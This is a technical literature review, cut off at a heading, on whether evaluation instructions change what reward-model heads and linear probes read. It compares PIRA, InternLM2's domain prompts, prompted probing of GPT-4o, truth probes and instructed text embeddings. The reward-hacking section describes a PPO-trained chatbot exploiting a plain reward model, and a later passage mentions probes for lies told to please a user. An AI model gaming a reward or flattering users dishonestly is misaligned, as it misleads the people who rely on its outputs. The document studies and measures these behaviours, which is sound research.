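Xue's plain models look normal on SHP when compared with the fully fine-tuned models in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025). Xue's LLaMA3-8B scores 67.2% and Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 64.6%, while the fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with three billion and one billion parameters score 66.5% and 64.4%. On HH, Xue's plain LLaMA3-8B scores 61.4%. On rm-static, a dataset derived from HH, a fully fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model scores 66.8%, and a fully fine-tuned Pythia-70M, which is more than a hundred times smaller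 than LLaMA3-8B, scores 60.5%. The test sets differ, but a plain model with eight billion parameters should probably score higher than 61% on HH. Part of the instruction's benefit on that dataset may come from compensating for a backbone that hardly trained.

### What the instruction adds to accuracy

Xue added PIRA's components to LLaMA3-8B one at a time. On HH-cleaned, the instruction alone raised the plain model's accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%. Averaging over four instructions brought it to 73.9%, four dropout passes to 75.1%, and the full method to 75.5%. The instruction accounts for 8.7 points of the full method's 11.2-point gain. On SHP, the instruction raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.2%, which is 2.0 points of the full method's 3.3-point gain.

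For HH-cleaned, Xue also reports standard deviations of 2.1 for the plain model and 1.6 with the instruction. If these describe accuracy over the three seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, far smaller than the 8.7-point gain. If the noise on SHP is similar, the 2.0-point gain there would not be convincing by itself.

Xue tested the two kinds of averaging separately and found small effects. Averaging over six instructions instead of using one raised accuracy on HH-cleaned from 73.2% to 74.4%. Averaging over twelve dropout passes instead of using one raised it from 72.9% to 74.2% and added 7% to the running time. Even a linear head would be expected to show the dropout gain, because the baseline is a single noisy pass with dropout on.

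For a broader comparison, Xue trained Thomas without and with the instruction. Thomas is an earlier method that scores each response in four passes with different dropout masks. Each cell gives pairwise accuracy without the instruction, then with it.

| Backbone | HH | Oasst | SHP | UltraFeedback | Alpaca-farm | HH-cleaned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 / 63.8 | 72.0 / 73.6 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 66.4 / 72.0 | 56.7 / 58.8 | 67.9 / 77.5 | 65.6 / 69.1 |
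| LLaMA3-8B | 61.7 / 64.9 | 72.3 / 73.5 | 68.1 / 69.4 | 67.0 / 70.5 | 56.8 / 59.9 | 64.9 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.6 / 64.3 | 67.2 / 70.6 | 64.2 / 66.4 | 61.8 / 69.6 | 56.5 / 59.7 | 62.6 / 63.0 | 62.0 / 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 / 64.4 | 71.3 / 71.9 | 65.5 / 67.2 | 64.9 / 70.6 | 56.9 / 60.6 | 65.0 / 76.9 | 64.0 / 68.6 |

The instruction helps in all 24 combinations, by an average of 3.5 to 4.6 points. Thomas without the instruction stays within about half a point of the plain baseline on every backbone, so dropout sampling cannot explain the gain. The full PIRA method adds only another 0.5 to 1.2 points on average. These results are good evidence for the accuracy claim, at least under these training settings.

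The gain is uneven across datasets, though. On the three larger backbones, HH-cleaned contributes nearly half of it, and without that dataset the four backbones' average gains fall to between 2.4 and 4.3 points. Label noise explains at best part of the difference between HH-cleaned and HH. If a share η of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2η. For noise alone to reduce LLaMA3-8B's gain from 11.7 points on HH-cleaned to 3.2 on HH, about 36% of HH's labels would have to be wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B also gains more on HH (4.7 points) than on HH-cleaned (0.4), although noisier labels should make the measured gain smaller.

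The next-largest gains, from 3.5 to 7.8 points, are on UltraFeedback. Its labels come from a language model that rated responses against written criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. PIRA's instructions resemble those criteria, so they may help a reward model match an AI judge's ratings more than predict what people prefer.

### Reward hacking and unfamiliar datasets

Training a chatbot against a reward model is another way to test the head, because reinforcement learning tends to find properties that raise the score without improving the response. A head that relies mostly on quality should be harder to exploit than one that relies on superficial features. Xue trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B chatbot on Alpaca-farm with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against a reward model of the same size, and used a larger "gold" reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to measure real progress.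 The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot was very small, which makes exploitation easier.

With the plain reward model, the reward rose rapidly and the chatbot's distance from its starting point showed sharp spikes. The gold reward rose and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation. With PIRA, the distance stayed bounded and the gold reward kept rising. GPT-4o, as judge, also preferred the PIRA-trained chatbot's responses to those of chatbots trained with the plain reward model or with Thomas plus the instruction.

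Neither of Xue's comparisons isolates the effect of the instruction. PIRA differs from the plain reward model in all three components, and averaging several reward estimates can reduce overoptimisation regardless of the input format. In the comparison with Thomas plus the instruction, both use the instruction, so any advantage for PIRA must come from something else. Xue names the gold model's backbone but not its input format, and if the gold model was trained with the same instructions, it could share some of PIRA's errors. A cleaner experiment would compare a plain reward model with one that differs only in the instruction, and have people or a gold model trained on plain input judge both.

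Xue also tested reward models on datasets outside their training data. PIRA consistently beat the plain baseline on Oasst and HH-cleaned, but its performance dropped on UltraFeedback, whose responses are longer and more complex. After testing subsets with controlled lengths, Xue attributed most of the drop to length and suggested that long responses make the instruction less effective. This fits the analysis of a single attention layer, where a longer response tends to leave the prefix a smaller share of attention.

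However, the main comparison shows some of the instruction's largest gains on the same dataset. Long responses evidently do not stop an instruction from working, so the problem seems to be the transfer from other data. Perhaps the instructed head learned a relation between length and quality that holds only for shorter responses. That would count against the hope that an instruction directs the head away from length, but Xue's results fit either explanation.

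### A reward model with a different prompt for each domain

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a scalar reward model both ways on a much larger scale. The model had seven billion parameters and a randomly initialised linear head, and was trained on up to 2.4 million comparisons from fields such as dialogue, summarisation, coding and mathematics. The system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, varied with the kind of data. The backbone's learning rate started at 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Xue's.

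Reward models trained with an evaluation instruction were more accurate on all six test sets than those trained without one. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.8% on SHP, by 7.1 points on summaries, by 5.1 points on mathematics, and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on three sets of Anthropic conversations.

These prompts also identify the kind of data the model is scoring. If people comparing summaries prefer brevity and people comparing Reddit replies prefer detail, a model trained on both has to infer from the text which preference applies, and a prompt for each domain makes that easy. Preferences can conflict severely between datasets. UltraRM-13B, another reward model in the same comparison, matched the InternLM2 model on one of the helpfulness sets but scored only 37.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness data, well below chance.

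A system prompt that differs by domain could change what the head reads, since the backbone could represent length one way for summaries and another way for replies. A meaningless tag for each domain might have the same effect without asking for an evaluation, so the control would replace each system prompt with such a tag.

PIRA draws its instructions at random, so they contain no information about where a comparison came from. Its instruction adds 1.3 to 2.2 points to Thomas on SHP, compared with 6.5 for InternLM2's prompts. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the gap would make sense if much of InternLM2's gain came from its prompts labelling the domain.

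### Rival explanations and missing controls

Even where Xue tests the instruction separately from the averaging, the experiment compares two whole input formats. The plain baseline just joins the question and the answer. PIRA uses a template with an instruction and separate slots for the question and answer, and a template can help by making clear where the response begins.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. The study used a frozen language model to encode each question and each possible answer separately, then trained two small nonlinear heads to match them. With plain text, the heads on Granite-4.2-3B, an IBM model, chose the right answer for 37.5% of the validation questions. Adding only the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" raised this to 47.1%, and a prompt that asked for a one-word summary raised it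 to 50.1%. Labels with no instruction therefore gave about three quarters of the prompt's benefit. These are single runs on a task unlike preference scoring, and some of the gain may depend on encoding questions and answers separately. Still, they show why a reward model needs the same control, PIRA's template without the instruction.

The instruction's presence could also matter more than its text, since any prefix affects later tokens. Xue reports neither of two controls that would test this. One replaces the instruction with an irrelevant passage of the same length, such as a description of the weather. The other scrambles the instruction's words, which is a stricter test because it keeps the vocabulary of evaluation but removes most of the meaning.

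Xue's explanation is that the instruction gives the randomly initialised head an easier start. A constant signal that the task is scoring would cancel when two responses' scores are compared, so the instruction would have to help by making quality easier for the head to read. If so, the model trained without the instruction should catch up with enough training.

A fair comparison of heads trained with and without the instruction would tune each version separately, train both until they stop improving, and try starting each head from a linear probe. Mantha's results suggest that separate tuning matters. Lowering the head's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 raised accuracy on unprompted text from 37.5% to 45.3%. The prompted version still led by ten points at the lower rate, although it also read three layers instead of one. A dropout rate of 0.3 helped on unprompted text but lowered accuracy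 on prompted text by about five points. Xue reports one set of learning rates, which may have suited one input better than the other if both versions used it.

Averaging scores over several instructions explains little of the gain, most of which appears without averaging. Drawing from ten instructions during training may help as a form of data augmentation, which varies training examples without changing their labels. A comparison usually appears with a different instruction on the second pass, which makes the head less likely to rely on incidental features of one input. Training with one fixed instruction would remove this variation, while training with ten irrelevant prefixes would keep the variation but remove the evaluative content.

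### From higher accuracy to different features

If PIRA passed all these controls, that would show its accuracy gain depends on what the instructions mean. It would still be unclear whether the instructions change which features the head reads, because Xue did not train probes for features such as quality, length and style, or compare the weights of the two heads.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that a benchmark score can reveal little about what a head reads. They trained linear heads on frozen models that process images and text. The heads learned to score a real caption above a copy with an error, such as a red fence changed to blue. Li and colleagues then split the altered captions by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the change, and trained a head on each group.

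The two heads had similar accuracy on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (claims that the image does not support). Both used the same backbone, so the difference came from the comparisons that trained them. In another analysis, the head's weight on length had opposite signs in the two-billion and eight-billion-parameter models, although both heads learned from the same kind of altered captions. These heads read an average over the response tokens at an intermediate layer, but similar benchmark accuracy should be just as able to hide differences between heads that read the last token.

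A researcher could run a similar test on PIRA by giving the plain model enough extra comparisons to match the instructed model's overall accuracy, then testing both on pairs where the correct response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If the instructed model did better when the correct response was shorter and worse when it was longer, it would be relying less on length. If the two models performed similarly on each kind of pair, that would suggest the instruction had only helped the head learn the same preferences from fewer comparisons.

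## Linear probes on frozen models, with and without a task description

In Xue's experiments, the backbone could adapt to an instruction during training. A linear probe on a frozen backbone rules this out, so a task description can affect the result only by changing the representations.

Fitting a probe is also more predictable than training a reward model. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, and training to convergence reaches it from any starting point. Xue attributes PIRA's gain to an easier start for the head, but an easier start cannot explain a gain in this kind of probe. The strength of the penalty still matters, because a faintly encoded feature needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages.

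Many of these probes classify single texts instead of ranking two responses to the same prompt. Their usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding the same vector to every representation changes neither AUROC nor reward differences.

### Prompted probing in GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared probes on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without a task description. They call the version with a description "prompted probing". They wanted to monitor text for unwanted content, and trained probes to detect harassment, violence, hallucination and sentiment.

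For harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. For hallucination, they took factual questions from SimpleQA, a dataset designed to be hard for GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o answer each one five times. They kept only the questions whose five answers were all right or all wrong, and no question appeared in both the training and test data. For sentiment, they used about 10,000 film reviews. The test sets contained 522 passages for each type of harmful content, 2,030 answers and 1,706 reviews.

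They compared three inputs:

- **No prompt:** the passage by itself, formatted as a chat message or conversation.
- **Suffix only:** the passage, followed by a request to evaluate whether it contains, for example, violence, and to answer yes or no.
- **Prefix and suffix:** a request to evaluate the passage, then the passage, then the question again.

The probe read the last token at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model, which worked best overall.

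Prompted probes outperformed unprompted ones, most clearly when labels were few. This matches Xue's report of better accuracy from fewer comparisons, but here the backbone was frozen and the starting point of training did not matter. This result is good evidence for the accuracy claim, at least for probes that classify text.

The narrowing gap also fits the idea that a prompt makes existing information easier to read. Tillman and Mossing used a strong penalty on large weights, which tends to keep the probe close to the average labelled difference when there are few examples, as in the earlier example with quality and length. In their software, the penalty stays fixed while the total loss grows with the number of examples, so more data lets the probe put larger weights on faint features.

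### Why a suffix might be enough

The suffix alone improved the probes almost as much as the prefix and suffix together, so Tillman and Mossing used only the suffix in their other experiments. A suffix cannot change the vectors at the passage tokens, so most of the gain must come from computation at the tokens after the passage. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model collect information about the concept at the last token, where the probe can read it.

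The last token also has a different function in the two conditions. After a yes-or-no question, the model is about to produce its answer, so the last token's representation probably contains much of that answer. At the end of a plain passage, nothing calls for a verdict about violence. A probe may therefore do better with the prompt because it can read a judgement that the model doesn't make without it.

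PIRA, by contrast, puts its instruction before the response. Tillman and Mossing did not test a prefix without a suffix, so their results support evaluation instructions in general more than PIRA's format. They also did not test an irrelevant suffix. Asking GPT-4o about harassment and then training a probe for violence, for example, would show whether the question has to name the right property. The prompted versions also turned chat conversations into plain text inside a single message, while the unprompted version kept the original chat format.

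### Changes of language and format

Tillman and Mossing also trained harassment and violence probes on English passages and tested them on passages in other languages. In a second test, they trained probes on one format, either single messages or multi-turn conversations, and tested them on the other. Both tests compared prompted and unprompted probes that performed equally well on the kind of data they were trained on. On the new kind of data, prompted probes matched or beat unprompted ones for both categories in both tests. The two methods differed more when the language changed than when the format changed.

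Two probes that are equally accurate on English passages but differ in accuracy on other languages cannot be ranking all texts the same way. The unprompted probe may have relied partly on English words that correlate with harassment, and the prompted one on something closer to the concept. This difference is the best evidence for the feature claim in these experiments.

The evidence is still modest. Tillman and Mossing describe the results as somewhat mixed, and the test sets are small. An AUROC of 0.9 on the full harassment test set would have a standard error of nearly 0.02, and splitting the set by language makes the error larger. Prompted probes also need fewer labels to reach a given performance, so a prompted and an unprompted probe that perform equally well on English passages may have trained on different amounts of English text. That difference could itself affect how well they transfer.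 Tillman and Mossing leave open whether prompted and unprompted probes use shared representations.

### Probes on a judging prompt

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to predict which of two texts people prefer, which is closer to a reward model's task. Each prompt contains two texts, a question about which is better by some criterion, such as coherence, and a sentence stating a verdict. That sentence ends in "1" in one copy of the prompt and "2" in the other, and the two copies form a contrast pair.

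Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the representations at the verdict token in the two copies. Maiya and colleagues subtract the average φ₁ from every φ₁ and the average φ₂ from every φ₂, which removes the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2". The probe then gives

P(text 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(φ₁ − φ₂))

Each input contains both texts, and the two inputs differ only in the stated verdict. The probe therefore measures whether a verdict fits the texts, although the formula looks like Bradley–Terry.

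Supervised probes learn w from labels. Unsupervised probes use the top principal component, which is the direction along which the differences φ₁ − φ₂ vary most. On human preferences between chatbot responses from MT-Bench, both kinds reached an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score.)

Maiya and colleagues also used three datasets on text quality and three on common sense. Unsupervised probes beat the model's own choice between "1" and "2" in all but one case, and supervised probes often did better than unsupervised ones. With 5,000 labelled examples, supervised probes on frozen Gemma 2 models beat versions of the same models fine-tuned to give the verdict, either with LoRA or in full. Both kinds of probe were more robust than the model's own choice on most sets of examples designed to mislead a judge.

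All these probes used a judging prompt. The experiments therefore show how well probes can work with an evaluation instruction, but they do not measure how much the instruction contributes or test the accuracy claim.

### Similar accuracy from very different directions

Maiya and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 70B to test whether probes transfer between datasets. They trained a probe on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 score on each test set.

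| Test data | Supervised probes | Unsupervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (news summaries) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA (short stories) | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO (questions about time) | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

The unsupervised probes performed almost identically whichever dataset they were trained on. Most of their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one another, ignoring the sign. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The supervised directions had cosine similarities close to zero, yet some of those probes transferred very well. For example, the probe trained on ROCStories scored 0.96 on MCTACO.

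Right angles between the supervised probes' directions don't show that the probes read different features. The representations have 8,192 entries and each probe had about 5,000 training examples. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels, so much of its direction may be accidental. The accidental part does little harm if the representations hardly vary along it.

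Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using probes for true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version that accounted for how much the representations vary in each direction explained 98%. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence for the feature claim.

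A high cosine can also mislead. The unsupervised probes used similar directions for two different properties, the coherence of a news summary and the order of events in a story. Perhaps the direction tracks whether the stated verdict agrees with the model's own judgement, and the prompt determines what the model judges. If so, a single fixed head could read coherence under one instruction and surprise under another, and comparing head directions would not reveal the change.

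Maiya and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the last token's representation at every layer while the model judged the text itself. The model's F1 score changed by between −0.01 and 0.03, so its judgements did not seem to depend on that direction. This matters less for a reward model, whose score depends on the head direction by construction, but it means a head can read a feature that the backbone would not use to judge the text.

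### How an instruction changes the most prominent feature

Unsupervised probes are trained without labels, so they show how an instruction affects a feature's prominence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find a model's knowledge without labels, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. CCS looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, while avoiding the uninformative answer of one half for both. They proved that an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this rule as well as truth can.

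CCS and other unsupervised methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half their film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. Many of the probes for the language model Chinchilla-70B detected the random word, and accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

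They also tried three natural prompts on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt added instructions to interpret questions literally, research each answer carefully and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt presented these as instructions to a Professor Smith. The "literal" and "professor" prompts both improved the unsupervised probes on Chinchilla-70B, but the differences were less systematic on other models.

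*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated this test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims. It included a supervised probe, which makes the result more useful here. The table shows accuracy.

| Probe | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
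| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The added instructions made truth easier to find without labels, but did not help a probe trained with labels. A reward head trained on a few hundred comparisons might fall somewhere in between, because its labels only partly guide it and prominent features still have an advantage. This would explain why an instruction helps most when labels are scarce. But the default prompt already asked whether the answer was true, so the test measures the effect of making an instruction more detailed, not the effect of having one.

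Laurito and colleagues also developed a way to keep distractions such as the random words from misleading the probes, but it did not remove the differences in results between the three prompts. These experiments show that context can determine which feature an unsupervised probe finds. They are weaker evidence about supervised heads, because equal accuracy under the three prompts does not show whether the supervised probes relied on the same features.

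### What happens when the direction stays fixed

The representation claim needs a different test, one that keeps the direction fixed and changes only the context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained probes to recognise true statements, then added premises before the statements being judged. For a question about when New York has its shortest days, one premise was that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

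One of their probes, trained on Llama 2 7B without any premises, gave school science statements an average probability of 0.50. With premises added, the average rose to 0.78 for statements the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for statements they contradicted. The same direction therefore ranked statements differently depending on context, as the representation claim requires.

But much of the effect did not depend on the premise's meaning. Replacing a premise with random characters changed the probability by about as much, on average, as adding the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had about 90% of the real one's effect. For a similar probe trained with premises present, these figures fell to 52% and 58%. The irrelevant-text control that Xue's study lacks is therefore just as necessary when the head is fixed.

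In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues moved the representations of the premises along the probe direction in Llama 2 13B, which changed the probabilities of the following statements by up to about ten percentage points. Unlike the directions that Maiya and colleagues removed, this one seems to play some part in the model's later computation.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how an instruction affects a linear "factuality" direction. They found the direction using Gemma 3 27B's representations of right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, with no other text in the context. They then added a short conversation in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The instruction greatly weakened the separation between right and wrong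 answers to new science questions. After two examples of opposite answers, wrong answers scored higher than right ones.

The reversed order is strong evidence for the representation claim, because a constant shift could not have produced it. It does not show that a mild instruction to evaluate a response would have a similar effect.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe's direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, to get a direction that would stay consistent with the facts. This supports a version of the feature claim, because the training contexts can determine which of two correlated features a probe learns. PIRA's ten instructions would separate such features less well, since none reverses which answer is right.

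Even the new direction changed during some role-played conversations. In one about whether the model was conscious, it reversed on questions about consciousness but stayed roughly stable on general facts. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting lies told to please a user or statements made under a prompt to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so a suitable shared direction existed that training on one kind of context had not found.

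### When a prompt leaves only a constant trace

Some instructions do not change how a model represents texts relative to one another. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared representations of the same queries with and without a system prompt in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities between tokens and ignores constant shifts, rotations and uniform changes of scale.

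On average across the 14 smaller models, prompts that gave the model a persona clearly changed this pattern in 50% of layers, formatting prompts in 45%, and safety prompts in only 7%, about the same as minimal prompts. Yet a linear classifier could identify the type of prompt at every layer.

A safety prompt therefore leaves a readable trace while barely changing the relations between tokens. If an evaluation instruction had a similar effect, much of it would cancel in the difference between two rewards. Usama and Chang did not test evaluation instructions, and their measure could miss a small change along a head's direction. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that an instruction changes how a model scores responses just because it leaves a readable trace.

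### Training new probes with a correctness question

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, come closest to testing the feature claim directly. They trained probes on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Each statement appeared either alone or with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it.

Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks, ranging from single facts to counting cities in a list and solving arithmetic with up to three operations. They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Before training each probe, they subtracted the average representation, so a constant shift from the instruction could not affect the result.

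The plain and instructed probes mostly had low cosine similarity, and for simple facts they were almost at right angles. Plain probes also did worse on instructed representations, and much worse at some layers for simple facts. Both results support the representation claim, but the instruction might only have moved the same feature to a different direction.

Transfer between tasks is a better test of the feature claim, because each probe is tested on the input format it was trained on. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to statements about cities without an instruction, but its average AUROC on those statements was 0.96 with one. For one-step arithmetic, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The arithmetic labels were the same in both conditions, so the instruction must have changed what the probes learned from them, apparently to something closer to correctness in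 general.

The same experiments do not support the accuracy claim. The instruction did not consistently help probes on the task they were trained on, and it sometimes lowered their best performance. Probes trained on other tasks did poorly on counting problems under every prompt. An instruction can therefore change which features a probe reads without making it more accurate on data like its training data.

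### Which part of the instruction matters

Poulis and colleagues ran several of the controls that Xue's study lacks. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer:" and leaving only the question before the statement gave directions very similar to the plain ones. A prefix by itself therefore seems to have had little effect on the probe's direction. This may also be true of PIRA, although a longer instruction or a larger model might behave differently.

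They also kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with meaningless words or a request to read the sentence. The directions still differed from the plain ones, though less than with a correctness question, but transfer between tasks looked much the same as without a prompt. Extra text and a cue to answer could therefore explain part of the change in direction, but the improved transfer depended on asking about correctness.

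The improvement varied by model. In the two Llama models it appeared in probes trained on arithmetic, and in the two Gemma models it was more pronounced in probes trained on counting. All four models had between two and nine billion parameters. The statements were short and clearly true or false, whereas a preference between two chatbot responses can depend on several qualities.

Correctness questions with different wordings produced similar probe directions. This seems to conflict with *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), which studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In that study, two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording changed, the average cosine fell to 0.37.

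Noël subtracts the average representation under an ordinary prompt from the average under a prompt that announces a test, so the wording of both prompts directly affects the result. Poulis and colleagues compare true and false statements under the same prompt, so any constant effect of its wording cancels. A reward head is also trained on differences between responses under the same instruction. Its direction should therefore depend less on the exact wording than Noël's results might suggest.

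## Text embeddings conditioned on an instruction

Most probing studies look at one property at a time, such as truth. Search and clustering tools compare documents using vectors called text embeddings, and research on these embeddings examines different properties of the same text. The tools usually treat texts as alike if their embeddings have a high cosine similarity. But two positive reviews can be about different things, so some embedding models take an instruction that names the aspect to compare. If a camera review's nearest neighbours change from other camera reviews to other five-star reviews, the instruction has probably changed how the vectors relate to one another.

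Cosine similarity can mislead us about a reward head because it can change when the same vector is added to both embeddings. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both raises it to 0.96, but the difference between their rewards stays the same.

### How an instruction enters an embedding

In an early approach, described in *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) wrote instructions for 330 tasks and trained an embedding model, INSTRUCTOR, to encode each text together with its instruction. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of related texts, such as a question and its answer, and pushes other pairs apart. INSTRUCTOR beat the previous best results by an average of 3.4% on 70 tasks, 66 of which were not in its training data.

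Language models can also produce embeddings without any such training. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced PromptEOL, a template that puts the text in quotation marks, continues with "means in one word:" and takes the vector at the last token, where the model is about to produce the word. PromptEOL grew out of a BERT template, described in *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024), in which the model fills in a blank after "means". The wording of these templates can matter a lot. Changing one word of a BERT template, without changing its meaning, cut the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.73 to 0.34, apparently because the new version no longer implied a one-word answer.

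*Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Yamada and Zhang, 2025) presents PonTE, which adds an aspect to the kind of prompt PromptEOL uses. It asks the model to express the text in one word "in terms of" that aspect, such as its product category. The aspect comes after the text, so it works as a suffix.

*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the instruction as a question and embeds the answer. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" give the same answer to "Do they love animals?" but different answers to "What animals do they love?" The researchers trained their model, InBedder, on about 200,000 passages with questions and answers, after removing common function words from the answers, which left fewer than three words per answer on average. In the version built on Llama 2 7B, the best embedding was the vector from which the model predicts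 the first word of its answer. That vector comes from the last token of the prompt, where a reward head would also read.

### The same text under two instructions

Peng and colleagues also built tests that a model can pass only by following the instruction. One of them, IntentEmotion, contains customer messages in groups of three. The first message has the same purpose as one of the others and the same mood as the other, and the instruction determines which of the two should be closer to it. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates under the two instructions. A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answer both times, so its two rates add up to 100% and its score cannot exceed 50. InBedder scored 90, while INSTRUCTOR scored 48, which is no evidence that it followed the instruction.

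In a second test, InstructSTSB, each pair of sentences appears once with a question that distinguishes them and once with a question that does not. A model that ignores the question would have a correlation of zero with the right answers. InBedder scored 0.22 and INSTRUCTOR scored −0.15. A model can evidently do well on a broad benchmark, with an instruction in every input, and still fail to change which aspect of the text it represents when the instruction changes.

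Newer models do better on some of these tests. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which learned from texts paired with instructions. They scored IntentEmotion by adding the two success rates, so 100 means ignoring the question and 200 means always following it. The model scored 190 with the instruction. On 2,144 New York Times articles, which it had to group by topic and then by country, the instruction raised the average V-measure from 55.9 to 68.4. (V-measure is 0 when clusters are unrelated to the true labels and 100 when they match perfectly.)

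But on InstructSTSB, the same model scored slightly below zero. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training with one instruction for a whole task teaches a model to shift all the task's embeddings together rather than to pick out what a question is about. If so, part of the model's response to an instruction is a shared shift, which would cancel in a reward difference.

Yamada and Zhang tested how an instruction affects text embeddings when the model has not been trained to produce them. They clustered Amazon reviews by product category and by star rating, and tweets by emotion. Each table cell gives the V-measure for PromptEOL, whose prompt names no aspect, then for PonTE, whose prompt names the relevant one.

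| Language model | Reviews by category | Reviews by rating | Tweets by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.6 / 27.7 | 27.2 / 27.7 | 6.5 / 18.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 6.1 / 25.3 | 27.4 / 31.7 | 22.7 / 43.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 9.9 / 30.9 | 20.4 / 23.8 | 9.5 / 24.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 9.4 / 30.5 | 30.8 / 34.1 | 31.7 / 45.9 |

Without a named aspect, the embeddings grouped reviews much better by rating than by category, perhaps because the natural one-word summary of a review is a word like "great". Naming the category added 19 to 21 points, while naming the rating added at most 4. So the instruction mattered most when it named something the default summary left out. If the same holds for reward models, an instruction to judge helpfulness may add little where the backbone already makes helpfulness prominent.

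The comparison has some gaps. Yamada and Zhang chose the wording of each aspect by its score on validation data, and they did not test an irrelevant aspect. They do not report how well the category embeddings group reviews by rating, so we can't tell whether the category instruction made rating less prominent or only added information about category.

*Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that naming an aspect leaves much of the general embedding in place. On the tweets, a text's embeddings with and without the aspect had an average cosine similarity of 0.76. At one layer, their method computes the last token's attention output with the aspect hidden and subtracts it from the normal output. This raised the V-measure on tweets from 39.9 to 45.9. That gain is less impressive because Yamada and Zhang had already reported 45.9 for the unmodified method with the same language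 model, and Cheng and colleagues got only 39.9 when they reproduced it. The gains on reviews were about two points.

*CIM-Embed* (2026) trained a model on images and text to group products by whatever attributes an instruction names, and built a benchmark of 449 such tasks. In controlled comparisons, it found that a model can get better at grouping without reliably changing its groups when the instruction changes. *The Geometry of Prompting*, by Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, likewise found that prompting methods with similar performance changed representations in different ways.

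### Irrelevant and reworded instructions

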